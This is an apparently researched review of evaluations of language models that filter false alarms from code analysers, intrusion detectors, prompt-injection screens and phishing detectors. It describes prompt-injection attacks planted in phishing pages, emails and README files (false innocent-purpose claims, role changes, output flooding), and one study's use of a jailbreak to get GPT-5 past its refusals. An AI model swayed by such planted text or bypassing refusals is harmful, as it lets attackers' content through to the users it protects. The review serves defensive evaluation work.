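Many other tests use public code, and several use the OWASP Benchmark. This benchmark, from a software-security non-profit, is a web application with almost 3,000 test cases. Some are real vulnerabilities and some are decoys meant to provoke a false alarm. In one decoy, text from an untrusted web request goes into a list between two harmless entries. The program deletes the first entry and then picks the last one, so the untrusted text never reaches the database. The analyser CodeQL raises a false alarm because it detects untrusted text going into the list and an entry coming out, but doesn't account for the deletion.

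Iranmanesh and colleagues tested ZeroFalse, the system that fills in a fixed form for the model, on this benchmark with ten models in October 2025. CodeQL had raised 1,974 alarms, of which 525 were false. The paper's precision and recall measure how well a model identifies false alarms, so precision falls when the model dismisses real vulnerabilities. Based on counts calculated from these scores, xAI's Grok 4 removed roughly 448 of the 525 false alarms and dismissed roughly 9 of the 1,449 real vulnerabilities. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, removed about 472 false alarms and dismissed about 72 real vulnerabilities.

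They also built a smaller set, OpenVuln, from seven open-source Java projects with published vulnerabilities. The table gives counts for seven of the ten models.

| Model | False alarms removed (of 35) | Real vulnerabilities lost (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 33 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 30 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 23 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 19 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 0 |
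| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0 |

GPT-5's result is better than anything in the Tencent study, but it rests on only 23 real vulnerabilities and 35 false alarms. A filter that discards 12% of real vulnerabilities, as LLM4PFA did with Claude, would still keep all 23 about one time in twenty. The cases are also clustered. Two projects, Keycloak and JSPWiki, supply 29 of the false alarms and none of the real vulnerabilities, while a single project, Spark, supplies 11 of the real ones. A model that handles one recurring pattern in Keycloak correctly therefore gets many answers right at once.

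Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well as Grok 4 on the OWASP Benchmark but removed only 8 of 35 false alarms on OpenVuln. Iranmanesh and colleagues take this as a sign that models can overfit to benchmark patterns that ordinary code lacks. The decoy with the list has such a pattern, since the harmless text that reaches the database is "moresafe". But Gemini erred on the side of caution, keeping most of the false alarms and dismissing no real vulnerabilities, so a team using it would have wasted time without becoming less safe.

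The paper ranks models by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. This measure can rank a program that misses vulnerabilities above one that misses none. A program that dismissed all 58 alarms in OpenVuln would miss every vulnerability and still score 0.75, while Gemini, which missed none, scored 0.37. With a basic prompt that left out the data's path and the rules for each kind of weakness, nine of the ten models scored below 0.75. The full ZeroFalse prompt raised GPT-5 from 0.62 to 0.96 and gpt-oss-20b from 0.52 to 0.90, which agrees with the finding at Tencent that a model needs the right context. But it lowered Gemini's score, and on the OWASP Benchmark it lowered the scores of three other models.

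The software company Datadog sells a filter of this kind and also tested it on the OWASP Benchmark. In *Using LLMs to filter out false positives from static code analysis*, a post on the company's site, Maring and Qian write that the chosen configuration achieved "strong false positive and true positive detection rates". They give neither rate, so the company's claim cannot be compared with the results above. They also describe adjusting the prompt, the model and its settings in turn on the benchmark, and do not mention testing the final version on separate code. A configuration chosen for its results on one set of cases will usually do less well on others.

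The post's description of how Datadog tuned its prompts is more useful. Prompts that were good at catching real vulnerabilities let more false alarms through, while prompts that were good at removing false alarms risked missing real issues, so rewording the prompt in effect moved a threshold. The product shows a verdict and a confidence level next to each finding, and users can still view the findings it has marked as false. A high score on this benchmark would prove little about the value of a language model, because Datadog has announced 100 percent accuracy on it for a different product, which detects vulnerabilities by monitoring the application while it runs.

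### Asking the model more than once

Some of a model's mistakes vary between runs, so it may dismiss a real bug once and uphold it the next time. Repeating the question exposes these mistakes, and the rule for handling disagreements determines which errors the system avoids. Suppose a model wrongly dismisses a real bug in 10% of runs and correctly dismisses a false alarm in 95%, and each run is independent. With a majority vote of three, the system dismisses the bug 2.8% of the time and the false alarm 99% of the time. If all three runs must agree to dismiss an alarm, it dismisses the bug only 0.1% of the time, but it also dismisses the false alarm only 86% of the time, which leaves more alarms to check.

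Real runs are not independent, because a model that analyzes a piece of code incorrectly will often make the same mistake every time. LLM4PFA with Claude lost 13 real bugs despite using a majority vote. Repetition cannot correct an error that recurs in every run. It would also do little for ZeroFalse, which configures its models to give the same answer each time as far as possible.

Wagner, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried to remove false alarms without losing any real vulnerability, using the OWASP Benchmark and one real software project. Step-by-step reasoning helped substantially, as did self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and taking the most common. With these techniques, some models identified about 62.5% of the false positives. That is well below the 94–98% in the Tencent study, and the difference gives an idea of how much filtering a team may have to give up to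 keep every real vulnerability.

In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques* (July 2026), Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University report much better figures. They tested three OpenAI models (o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) on three collections of programs. Juliet is a public suite of test cases, each with a known flaw or a corrected version of it. FormAI consists of C programs that a language model wrote, and SV-COMP comes from a competition for program-verification tools.

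Their consistency check runs the model several times and compares the verdicts. They define recall as the share of real bugs that the tool flags as needing repair or manual attention, so a real bug on which the runs disagree can still count as caught if the system sends it to a person. A false alarm sent to a person because the runs disagreed lowers specificity, which here is the share of false alarms that the tool correctly dismisses.

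The second method, reasoning evaluation, also starts with several runs. The model then reads the reasoning from each run and chooses a verdict, which can be right even when most of the runs are wrong. Suppose two runs dismiss a division-by-zero warning because they find no way for the divisor to be zero, while a third identifies a function that passes zero. A majority vote would dismiss the alarm, but comparing the arguments should reveal that the third run has concrete evidence. However, the model may choose a fluent explanation over a correct one, or repeat a mistake in the reasoning it reviews.

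With these methods, all three models reached at least 98% recall and 94.8% specificity on every collection. The consistency check alone was enough on Juliet and SV-COMP, while the FormAI figures come from combining it with reasoning evaluation. These minimums describe the finished systems, so they do not show how much each method contributed or how much each model improved.

At the minimum rates, a queue like Tencent's, with 105 real bugs and 328 false alarms, would lose about 2 bugs and about 311 false alarms. LLM4PFA with Claude removed about as many false alarms but lost 13 bugs. Much of the difference in lost bugs may come from the kind of code tested. Juliet isolates one flaw at a time and FormAI's programs are short and self-contained, while Tencent's alarms come from a large commercial system, where the models failed most often on long functions with many conditions.

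Klieber and colleagues also had the model write a program to trigger the reported bug, together with a check on whether the attempt was valid. The check rejected every attempt aimed at a false alarm, so an attempt that passed was strong evidence that the bug was real. A failed attempt gives little reason to dismiss an alarm, because the model may not have found the right input.

### Labels, remembered benchmarks and honest code

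Every count of lost bugs depends on someone's judgment of which alarms were real. Developers and reviewers made that judgment at Tencent, and a bug that both overlooked was recorded as a false alarm. An attacker would most like to find such bugs, yet a filter that dismisses them is scored as correct. If three of the 328 alarms labeled false were real and LLM4PFA with Claude dismissed all three, its losses would rise from 13 of 105 bugs to 16 of 108.

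Other collections rely on weaker labels. In OpenVuln, an alarm counts as real if it matches the published fix, so an alarm about a genuine flaw that nobody had reported would count as false. Feiglin and Dar (2026) built *SastBench*, a benchmark for the same task, from published vulnerabilities and analyser findings that they call "approximate" false positives. When Chen and colleagues evaluated VulnSAGE, they rechecked 48 reports by hand against the source code and, where one existed, the later fix. VulnSAGE classified 97 of 100 Juliet reports correctly, but in Juliet the right answers are known by construction.

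Klieber and colleagues labelled the FormAI alarms themselves, and in a few cases the model's explanation convinced them that their own label was wrong. This is to the model's credit, but it also shows how rechecking can bias a comparison in a model's favour. People tend to recheck a label that differs from the model's answer, but nothing prompts them to recheck one that matches it, even when both are wrong.

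Models may also have seen public benchmarks in training. Klieber and colleagues removed the identifying details from Juliet test cases and found that o4-mini could often still identify them. In a second experiment, with flipped verdicts, the model seemed to reason about the code instead of reciting a remembered answer, though they do not rule out overfitting. They therefore base their general claims mainly on FormAI, for which they never published their labels. The OWASP Benchmark is also public, and the vulnerabilities in OpenVuln date from 2014 to 2023, so their fixes were available online before GPT-5 was trained.

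Tencent's code is private, so it is the least likely of these collections to have been in a model's training data. For the same reason, outsiders cannot check its labels or repeat the test on the same alarms.

Nearly all of these evaluations measure only the final verdict. *Trusting the Tool* points out that tests of such combined systems do not separate how the model treats correct evidence from how it treats incorrect evidence. These systems give the model an analyser's findings as facts to reason from. A model that simply accepts the findings will do well whenever they are right, so a test in which they are nearly always right cannot reveal that the model accepts them unchecked.

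Nobody wrote the code in these collections to get a bug past a language model, so the effect of deliberately misleading comments and names has to be tested separately. ZeroFalse's prompt tells the model not to treat text inside the code as instructions, but Iranmanesh and colleagues report no test on code that contains instructions to the model. A filter that dismisses a real bug whenever text in the code tells it to would get the same score on these alarms as one that ignores such text.

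## Tests on intrusion alerts and prompt screening

A static-analysis alarm points to code, and software can fetch the related code. But an intrusion alert may record only that one machine contacted another in a way that matched a rule. The evidence for or against an attack is in other logs, so a model's results depend partly on whether it has to find that evidence itself.

### Alerts that arrive with their evidence

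In the March 2026 benchmark of 135 alerts, Jajodia and colleagues did most of the work of locating suspicious traffic before giving the alerts to the model. They split network traffic recordings from two public datasets, TII-SSRC-23 and CIC-IDS2017, into pieces of about 10,000 packets and ran two common intrusion detectors, Snort and Suricata, on them. An alert counted as true if it matched traffic that the dataset labels as malicious. The model received the alert, the matching recording and tools for examining it, and had to decide whether the alert was true or false.

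| Model | First dataset: real alerts missed (of 50) | First dataset: false alerts kept (of 50) | Second dataset: real alerts missed (of 5) | Second dataset: false alerts kept (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 3 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 18 | 1 | 16 |

GPT-5 dismissed every false alert in both datasets and caught 96% of the real ones in the first. In the second it caught 4 of 5, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99.5%, so the filter could miss most attacks or almost none. All four models caught 4 of 5, so the second dataset does not show which is best at catching real attacks. Across both datasets, GPT-5 caught 52 of 55 real alerts, with an interval from about 85% to 99%, but 50 of the 55 came from the first dataset.

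The perfect score on the 80 false alerts is also uncertain. Keeping none of them is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.5%, which would be enough for false alarms to outnumber real ones where attacks are rare.

GPT-5 was clearly a better detector than GPT-4o-mini because it missed fewer attacks and kept fewer false alerts in the first dataset. Its advantage over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is less clear. Claude caught two more attacks than GPT-5 in that dataset and kept four more false alerts, as one would expect from two equally good detectors with different thresholds.

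GPT-5 had stopped some tasks with policy-violation errors, so Jajodia and colleagues used a known jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, to make it complete every scenario. A normal deployment would not use a jailbreak, and without it some alerts might have ended with no verdict.

### Alerts that the model has to investigate

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) gives the model a single alert and has it decide what evidence to look up. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded activity on an enterprise network through Wazuh, a program that collects logs, raises alerts and lets analysts search both. An attack caused 225 of the test's 1,247 alerts.

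Tsegai and colleagues first compared five common ways of organising a model's work, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Direct-Prompt runs up to three searches and then gives a verdict. ReAct chooses each search based on the last one, and Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote. In Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, the model reviews its own verdict before submitting it. Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA to correct the faults they had found. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

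| Method | Attacks caught (of 225) | False alarms kept (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 134 | 1 |
| ReAct | 109 | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | 103 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | 110 | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 67 | 69 |
| AIDA | 218 | 12 |

Direct-Prompt had a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, but it missed 40.4% of attacks. Many of the misses followed searches that came back empty. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong machine or the wrong hour, but because most alerts are harmless, dismissing the alert is usually correct. Across the five methods, investigations that found nothing led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 of the 602 missed attacks.

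Asking the model to check its own verdicts made them less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. With both methods, the model caught fewer attacks after the review and left more false alarms, so the review did not just move a threshold. In Self-Refine, the model mostly reread what it had already found, and 74 of its 95 changes came without any new record. Klieber and colleagues had more success on code when a model compared the reasoning from several separate runs.

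AIDA splits the work among separate agents. The Strategist searches for evidence and commits to a verdict. A second agent sees the evidence and the verdict, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and challenges the verdict. A third decides or asks for more evidence. The agents are also instructed to treat a missed attack as far worse than a needless escalation, and not to take an empty search as evidence that the activity is harmless.

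The published figures allow a rough separation of these two changes' effects. The third agent overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all of them escalations of harmless alerts. Without this review, AIDA would have caught the same 218 attacks but with 43 false alarms instead of 12. Removing those false alarms without losing an attack is a real improvement in the detector. Direct-Prompt caught 134 attacks with 1 false alarm, and the Strategist's increase to 218 and 43 looks more like the result of a lower threshold for escalation, although the Strategist could also make more searches.

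Whether AIDA's extra detections are worth its extra false alarms depends on how common attacks are among the alerts. Attacks caused 18% of the alerts in this test. If they caused 1 in 1,000, then among 100,000 alerts Direct-Prompt would catch about 60 of the 100 attacks and keep about 98 false alarms, while AIDA would catch about 97 and keep about 1,170. AIDA would also cost about 11 cents per alert with GPT-4.1, compared with just under 2 cents for the cheapest method.

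The benchmark is also weak because two of Wazuh's rules, both about web requests that ended in an error, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line program that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false alarms, beating AIDA on both counts. Nobody could have known to choose those rules in advance, and on a busier website broken links would trigger them too. But Tsegai and colleagues adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording, so they may suit this kind of attack unusually well. When the team ran AIDA unchanged on a second recording with a wider range of attacks, it caught 19 of 20 and kept 2 of 317 false alarms. This is encouraging, though the second recording comes from the same family of datasets.

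Changing the model changed the balance between missed attacks and false alarms, even when the instructions stayed the same. On a subset with 54 attacks and 246 harmless alerts, AIDA with Google's Gemma4 31B caught every attack and kept about 31 false alarms. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, it caught 33 attacks and kept about 5 false alarms. A team that switches models may therefore unintentionally change its threshold.

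### Alerts from working organisations

Both of those benchmarks use recordings made for research. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) uses investigations from real security operations centres, with names and addresses disguised. Four of its seven authors work for Fluency Security. CORTEX also divides the work among several agents. One selects the kind of investigation an alert needs, others query logs and user records, and a last one assesses the findings.

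A single model without tools had a false-positive rate of 29.8%. Adding search tools reduced the rate to 24.9%, and CORTEX reduced it to 14.2%. Wei and colleagues list recall as a measure but omit it from their results table. Their other scores imply that the three systems missed about 35%, 31% and 22% of the alerts that needed action.

Those estimates assume the usual definition of a false-positive rate. The paper's wording is ambiguous and could also mean the share of dismissed alerts that were real, but the scores support the usual definition. Under that definition, all three systems' scores imply that about 39% of the test alerts needed action. Under the other, the share would be 39% for one system, 42% for another and 43% for the third, which is impossible because all three judged the same alerts.

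If the estimates are right, both error rates fell, so CORTEX was a better detector than a single model, not just less likely to escalate alerts. Its design favors escalation, because it escalates an alert whenever any of its investigations recommends doing so. Some of the improvement may come from the calibrated criteria that Wei and colleagues gave it for each kind of alert, such as two logins more than 500 miles apart in an impossibly short time. They describe giving the single models general instructions and worked examples. CORTEX was slower, taking a median of 152 seconds per alert compared with 45 for the single model with tools.

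The error rates are far higher than GPT-5's on the prepared recordings. Different models may explain part of the gap, but judging real-world alerts also takes local knowledge, such as whether a particular employee normally logs in from abroad. The 39% share of genuine alerts is also high. If only 1 in 100 alerts were genuine, a system that missed 22% of those and wrongly flagged 14.2% of the rest would raise about 18 false alarms for each genuine alert it caught.

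The intruders in all three collections had no reason to write log entries for a model to read, so the miss rates are for ordinary attacks.

### Screening prompts at a fixed false-positive rate

A detector that screens text for prompt injection usually runs without an analyst to review its decisions. It reads each request before another model receives it and blocks those it flags, so a false alarm denies a user an answer. Jacob and colleagues consider two options, in which either an application's developer screens only that application's requests or the company that runs the model screens everything it receives. The company's detector also has to read ordinary chatbot conversations, in which users rarely try to attack their own requests. Harmless requests are so numerous that even a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which blocks 1,000 in every million, affects many people.

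Jacob and colleagues found that Meta's detector PromptGuard flagged 2.9% of harmless items at its default threshold and caught 22.8% of attacks. They doubted that any provider would accept this many false alarms. Raising the threshold until PromptGuard flagged about 1% of harmless items reduced the share of attacks it caught to 12.8%. Meta had reported that PromptGuard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate on Meta's own data, so the choice of test items affected the detection rate more than the threshold did.

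Jacob and colleagues then compared detectors at four fixed false-positive rates. They built their own detector, PromptShield, by training existing language models on examples of attacks and harmless requests.

| Detector | Recall at 1% false positives | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
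| InjecGuard | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptGuard | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |

The large version of PromptShield caught more attacks than the older detectors at each of the four false-positive rates, so its advantage on this test did not come merely from a different threshold. Model size accounts for some of the difference. The smaller version, whose model is no larger than InjecGuard's, still caught twice as many attacks as InjecGuard at a 1% false-positive rate, but it had no usable threshold at 0.05%.

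The area under the ROC curve, a common summary of a detector, does not show much of this. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. PromptGuard has an area of 0.874 and InjecGuard 0.765, yet InjecGuard catches more attacks at three of the four rates in the table. Most of the area comes from thresholds that would block too many harmless requests to be usable.

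Several choices favour PromptShield. Its developers wrote the benchmark, and its training data included the same general types of attack as the test, though with different wording and source texts. They also set the thresholds on the test data and acknowledge that they should have used separate data. A threshold that gives a false-positive rate of 0.1% on one collection may give several times that on another. The test contained about 24,000 items in all, so a false-positive rate of 0.05% means fewer than 12 harmless items were wrongly flagged. A few unusual items could therefore shift the threshold and the recall measured at it.

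A detector's training data also affects which errors it makes. Adding chatbot conversations to PromptShield's training data reduced false alarms on such conversations. But it also reduced recall on application requests from 70.9% to 53.7% at the threshold that gives 0.05% false positives on those requests.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

A single false-positive rate can hide a group of harmless texts that a detector nearly always misclassifies. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for such groups in two kinds of defence. Some are separate filters, like PromptGuard. Others, such as StruQ and SecAlign, retrain the main model to resist injected instructions.

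To test trigger words, Li and colleagues take a harmless prompt and add a word that often occurs in examples of attacks, such as "sudo", the standard Linux command for running a program with administrator rights. For comparison, they add a different technical term of similar length to the same prompt. If only the trigger word leads to a refusal, the defence is reacting to the word and not to the request. They report that a single trigger word increased false refusals by up to 50%, while the comparison words had no such effect. The set with trigger words is small, at 113 prompts, but the paired design makes it hard to attribute the extra refusals to the original prompts.

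Another test used prompts containing two harmless exam questions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 without a defence refused the second question 4% of the time. After training with StruQ, it refused the second question 90% of the time but the first only 6%. Many injections also consist of an unrelated second task, so refusing one may be acceptable for an application that handles one task at a time, but it is a serious fault for a chatbot whose users ask two things at once.

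Trigger words are a bigger problem for security teams, whose harmless documents are full of them. An administrator's guide contains "sudo" for good reason, and a report on an attack may quote the attack. If 1% of harmless requests contain a trigger word and a detector wrongly flags half of those, they alone produce a false-positive rate of 0.5%, five times a target of 0.1%. Raising the threshold would prevent some of these false positives, but the detector would also miss real attacks that it recognises by the same words, so it has to use better evidence instead.

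### General models as judges

A general-purpose model not trained specifically on injections might avoid this fault. Kao, Li and colleagues tested this idea in March 2026, in *You Told Me to Do It*, on README files, which explain how to install and use software. Harmless README files contain commands, file paths and links, so they superficially resemble attacks. They compared six general-purpose models with twelve scanners from a toolkit called LLM Guard, which they describe as rule-based. Some files contained the hostile instruction, and others only linked to it. Eight of the scanners detected no attacks. The table gives the share of files that three of the other four scanners and the six models flagged as unsafe.

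| Detector | Harmless files | Hostile instruction in the file | Hostile instruction behind a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymize scanner | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| BanSubstrings scanner | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| PromptInjection scanner | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
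| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished harmless files from hostile ones well when the hostile instruction was in the file. The PromptInjection scanner flagged 30% of each kind of file, so changing its threshold could not have produced such a result. The three models were better detectors than the scanner, and they did not flag every command in an installation guide.

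The scanners were weak baselines, however, because neither was designed to recognise a hostile instruction. Anonymize looks for personal details such as names and email addresses, and BanSubstrings was set to flag any file that contained one of five words, including "test" and "hello". Kao and colleagues did not include a detector trained like PromptShield, which would have been a stronger baseline.

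All six models missed most of the attacks whose hostile text was behind a link. If a model received only the README, that text was not in its input, and the failure is due as much to what the system collected as to the model's judgement. A scanner that flags 70% of harmless files will also catch such attacks, but only because it flags most files.

The models raised hardly any false alarms but missed attacks. The abstract's conclusion that neither kind of defence detects attacks reliably without too many false alarms therefore describes only the scanners. The published shares have only one decimal place, so small differences between models mean little. If each share came from 10 files, a false-positive rate of 0% would be compatible with a true rate as high as 31%, far above the rates at which Jacob and colleagues compare detectors.

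Kao and colleagues used a minimal prompt that asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the file was safe, followed by an explanation. They call the results a lower bound and expect that worked examples or step-by-step reasoning would catch more attacks, but that stricter filtering would also flag more legitimate installation files. They tested neither prediction, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 30% could reflect either a poor ability to tell safe files from unsafe ones or a higher threshold than GPT-4o's for calling a file unsafe. Distinguishing the two would require measuring both error rates under several versions of the prompt.

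## Experiments with hostile web pages, logs and accounts

PromptShield and competing detectors screened text that attackers had aimed at another model behind the detector. Koide and colleagues wrote text aimed at the detector itself and put it into phishing pages. They also ran the same detectors on harmless sites, so their results show how many false positives a defence against such text adds.

### Phishing pages written for the detector

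The team built imitation login pages for ten brands that phishers often copy, including Microsoft and Amazon. They wrote 25 hostile messages and inserted each one into every brand's page in eight ways, which made 2,000 pages. The detector had to return a structured answer with "true" or "false" for phishing.

Without the messages, the pages were easy to judge because their addresses were random letters that no real brand would use. Each detector recognised all ten unaltered pages in each of five runs, so failures on the altered pages come from the messages. Since recall was about 1 before the attack, the attack success rate can stand in for s, the share of correct verdicts that an attack reverses.

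Thirteen of the messages were meant to get a "harmless" verdict by claiming an innocent purpose for the page or assigning the model a different role. The other twelve were meant to prevent a usable verdict by provoking a refusal, breaking the answer's format or using up the model's output.

Koide and colleagues tested four models in three setups. The plain prompt contains only the question of whether the site is phishing. The detailed prompt, from the team's earlier detector, lists what to check in the address, source code and screenshot. The third setup is InjectDefuser, a defence the team built. In the table, "attack" is the attack success rate on the 2,000 altered pages, and "false" is the false-positive rate on 250 harmless sites.

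| Model | Plain prompt: attack | Plain prompt: false | Detailed prompt: attack | Detailed prompt: false | InjectDefuser: attack | InjectDefuser: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 1.6% | 10.1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 5.2% | 76.2% | 7.2% | 26.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 2.0% | 75.6% | 1.2% | 61.7% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 6.5% | 55.4% | 7.6% | 36.7% | 25.2% |

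With the plain prompt, even GPT-5 failed on 798 of the 2,000 pages. Switching to the detailed prompt alone cut that to about 202 and reduced the harmless sites GPT-5 wrongly flagged from 4 to 2. With the same detailed prompt, Grok 4 Fast failed on more pages and wrongly flagged more harmless sites than it had with the plain one.

These averages understate the risk because an attacker would favor the most effective of the 25 messages. Messages that claimed an innocent purpose for the page worked best, succeeding 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast with the plain prompt. A detector that doesn't follow instructions embedded in a page may still misclassify the page because of its false description of itself.

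### Missing verdicts counted as successes

Koide and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the model's answer was anything other than "true", including "false", refusals and answers that the software couldn't read. In one case, GPT-5 correctly listed the page's suspicious features but then put a nonsense word where the software expected "true" or "false". The team counted such answers because they break an automated system, whatever the model concluded.

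The attack success rate is therefore the share of pages for which the detector didn't return a "phishing" verdict. This equals the share of pages that get through if the system lets pages without a verdict pass, but overstates it if the system blocks them. Koide and colleagues don't split the overall figure into "harmless" and missing verdicts, but their results by type of message suggest a rough range. Messages with an innocent purpose account for about 233 of GPT-5's 798 failures. If those were all "harmless" verdicts and every other failure was a missing verdict, a system that blocks pages without a verdict would let through about 12% of pages instead of 40%. The true figure is probably in between, because assigning the model a different role also led to some "harmless" verdicts.

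### InjectDefuser and its price

InjectDefuser puts the page's content between unpredictable markers and instructs the model to treat it as untrusted evidence. It also splits the address into parts so that the model can easily find the real domain. It then looks up the brand the page appears to represent and adds that brand's genuine domains to the prompt if they are in its database. After the model answers, software checks the answer's format, repairs small errors and treats larger ones as a possible sign of tampering.

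The defence cut GPT-5's failures from 798 to 5, and the number of harmless sites it wrongly flagged barely changed, from 4 to 3. Grok 4 Fast also improved without flagging more harmless sites. The defence added about three seconds per analysis, for a total of just under 15 seconds, and less than a tenth of a cent per page in model fees.

InjectDefuser increased false positives much more for Gemma 3, the smallest of the four models. Gemma wrongly flagged about 16 of the 250 harmless sites without it and 63 with it, and attacks still succeeded on more than a third of the phishing pages. Suppose Gemma screened 10,000 pages, of which 100 were phishing and all 100 carried such attacks. At these rates, InjectDefuser would help it catch 28 more phishing pages but would add about 1,850 false alarms.

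Some of Gemma's gain came from flagging more pages indiscriminately. With InjectDefuser, it caught 63% of the altered pages, up from 35% with the plain prompt, but its false-positive rate rose to about 25%. Flagging a random fifth of the pages that Gemma passed with the plain prompt would have raised the false-positive rate to about the same level and the share of altered pages caught to about 48%. The defence did make Gemma better at telling the two kinds of page apart, but random flagging would have produced nearly half of the improvement in detection.

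The 0.3% result for GPT-5 applies to fixed attacks that the defender had anticipated. Koide and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the defence, InjectDefuser, whose prompt warns the model about the same kinds of pretext that the messages use. They did not then revise the messages to get around the warning, and an adaptive attacker might do better. Which brand a page imitated also made little difference, so the 2,000 pages are closer to 200 distinct attacks, each repeated on ten brands.

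The false-positive test leaves out the harmless sites that the defence is most likely to flag wrongly. Koide and colleagues drew their 250 harmless sites at random from the least visited tenth of a list of a million popular domains. Probably few of these, if any, were genuine security-training or research sites, which truthfully describe themselves in the way the hostile messages did. A detector that has learned to discount such statements may flag these sites more often. The filters that Li and colleagues tested made a similar error when they rejected harmless text containing words common in attacks.

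### Real phishing pages

Koide and colleagues also altered 25 real phishing pages that every detector had already recognised. They inserted each of three types of message (innocent purpose, changed role and flooding) in three ways, which gave 225 altered pages.

| Model | Plain prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 20.9% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2% | 43.6% | 25.8% |
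| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 62.2% | 48.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.1% | 45.3% | 20.4% |

GPT-5 with InjectDefuser failed on 20 of these real pages, about 35 times its failure rate on the synthetic pages. The choice of messages doesn't easily explain the increase, since GPT-5 had failed on only five synthetic pages across all 25 messages. But each real page appears nine times in the set, so the 20 failures could come from as few as three phishing sites. With InjectDefuser, the other three models did about as well on the real pages as on the synthetic ones, or better, so the defence was not weaker in general.

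The attacks had a smaller effect when the team left the page unchanged and gave the attacker much less room for text. With the plain prompt, these attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 20% of 200 tests and never against Gemma. InjectDefuser stopped all of them for GPT-5. For Grok 4 Fast, it let 16 attacks succeed, compared with 4 under the detailed prompt.

Attacks can still succeed when the model has a narrower task. Some phishing detectors ask a model only whether a page requests a password, or which brand it shows, and other software then decides whether the page is phishing. On 40 altered screenshots, attacks against GPT-5 succeeded in 8 cases for the password question and 5 for the brand question.

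These rates exclude phishing that a model would miss anyway, which can be a lot, because every detector had recognised the 25 real pages beforehand. *Can MLLMs Detect Phishing?* (2025) reports that GPT-5 missed between 15.6% and 71.5% of the items in three collections of phishing aimed at academics, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 1% or less. Accuracy and miss rate add up to 100% in each collection, which suggests that the collections contain only phishing. A model that called everything phishing would get a perfect score, so the figures don't show that Gemini is the better detector.

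Koide and colleagues also do not show that attackers have more influence over a language model than over the detectors it replaces, because they did not run an older detector, such as one that compares logos with a list of known brands, on the altered pages. Text written to persuade a reader would presumably not affect such a detector, but attackers have other ways to evade it. The team searched real phishing sites for this kind of text and found no clear examples, so few sites were probably using it at the time.

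### Phishing emails

Similar attacks did far less damage to detectors that read emails. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. When they added one instruction to 1,000 phishing emails, the models classified 4.2%, 1.3% and 12.3% of them as safe. These figures may overstate the effect because they include emails the models would have missed without the instruction.

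In a second test, hostile messages seem to have helped two of the three models detect phishing. Hasan and colleagues took phishing emails that the models could recognise and had GPT-4o rewrite 189 of them in polished business language. Claude then missed 24 of the 189, GPT-4o missed 8 and Grok-3 missed none. The researchers next added six types of hostile message to the rewritten emails, making 1,134 emails in all. If the messages had had no effect, Claude would have missed about 144 of these and GPT-4o about 48, but they missed 33 and 13. The most likely explanation is that a message addressed to the detector looks suspicious in itself, so the models caught emails they had previously missed. Grok-3 did worse with the messages added, missing 18.

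Hasan and colleagues excluded answers they could not extract a verdict from, whereas Koide and colleagues counted them as successes. An attack that made a model refuse would therefore raise the success rate in Koide and colleagues' study but be left out of Hasan and colleagues' results. This can't explain the whole gap, since the messages that worked best on web pages were pretexts rather than attempts to cause a refusal, and some of the email messages used pretexts too.

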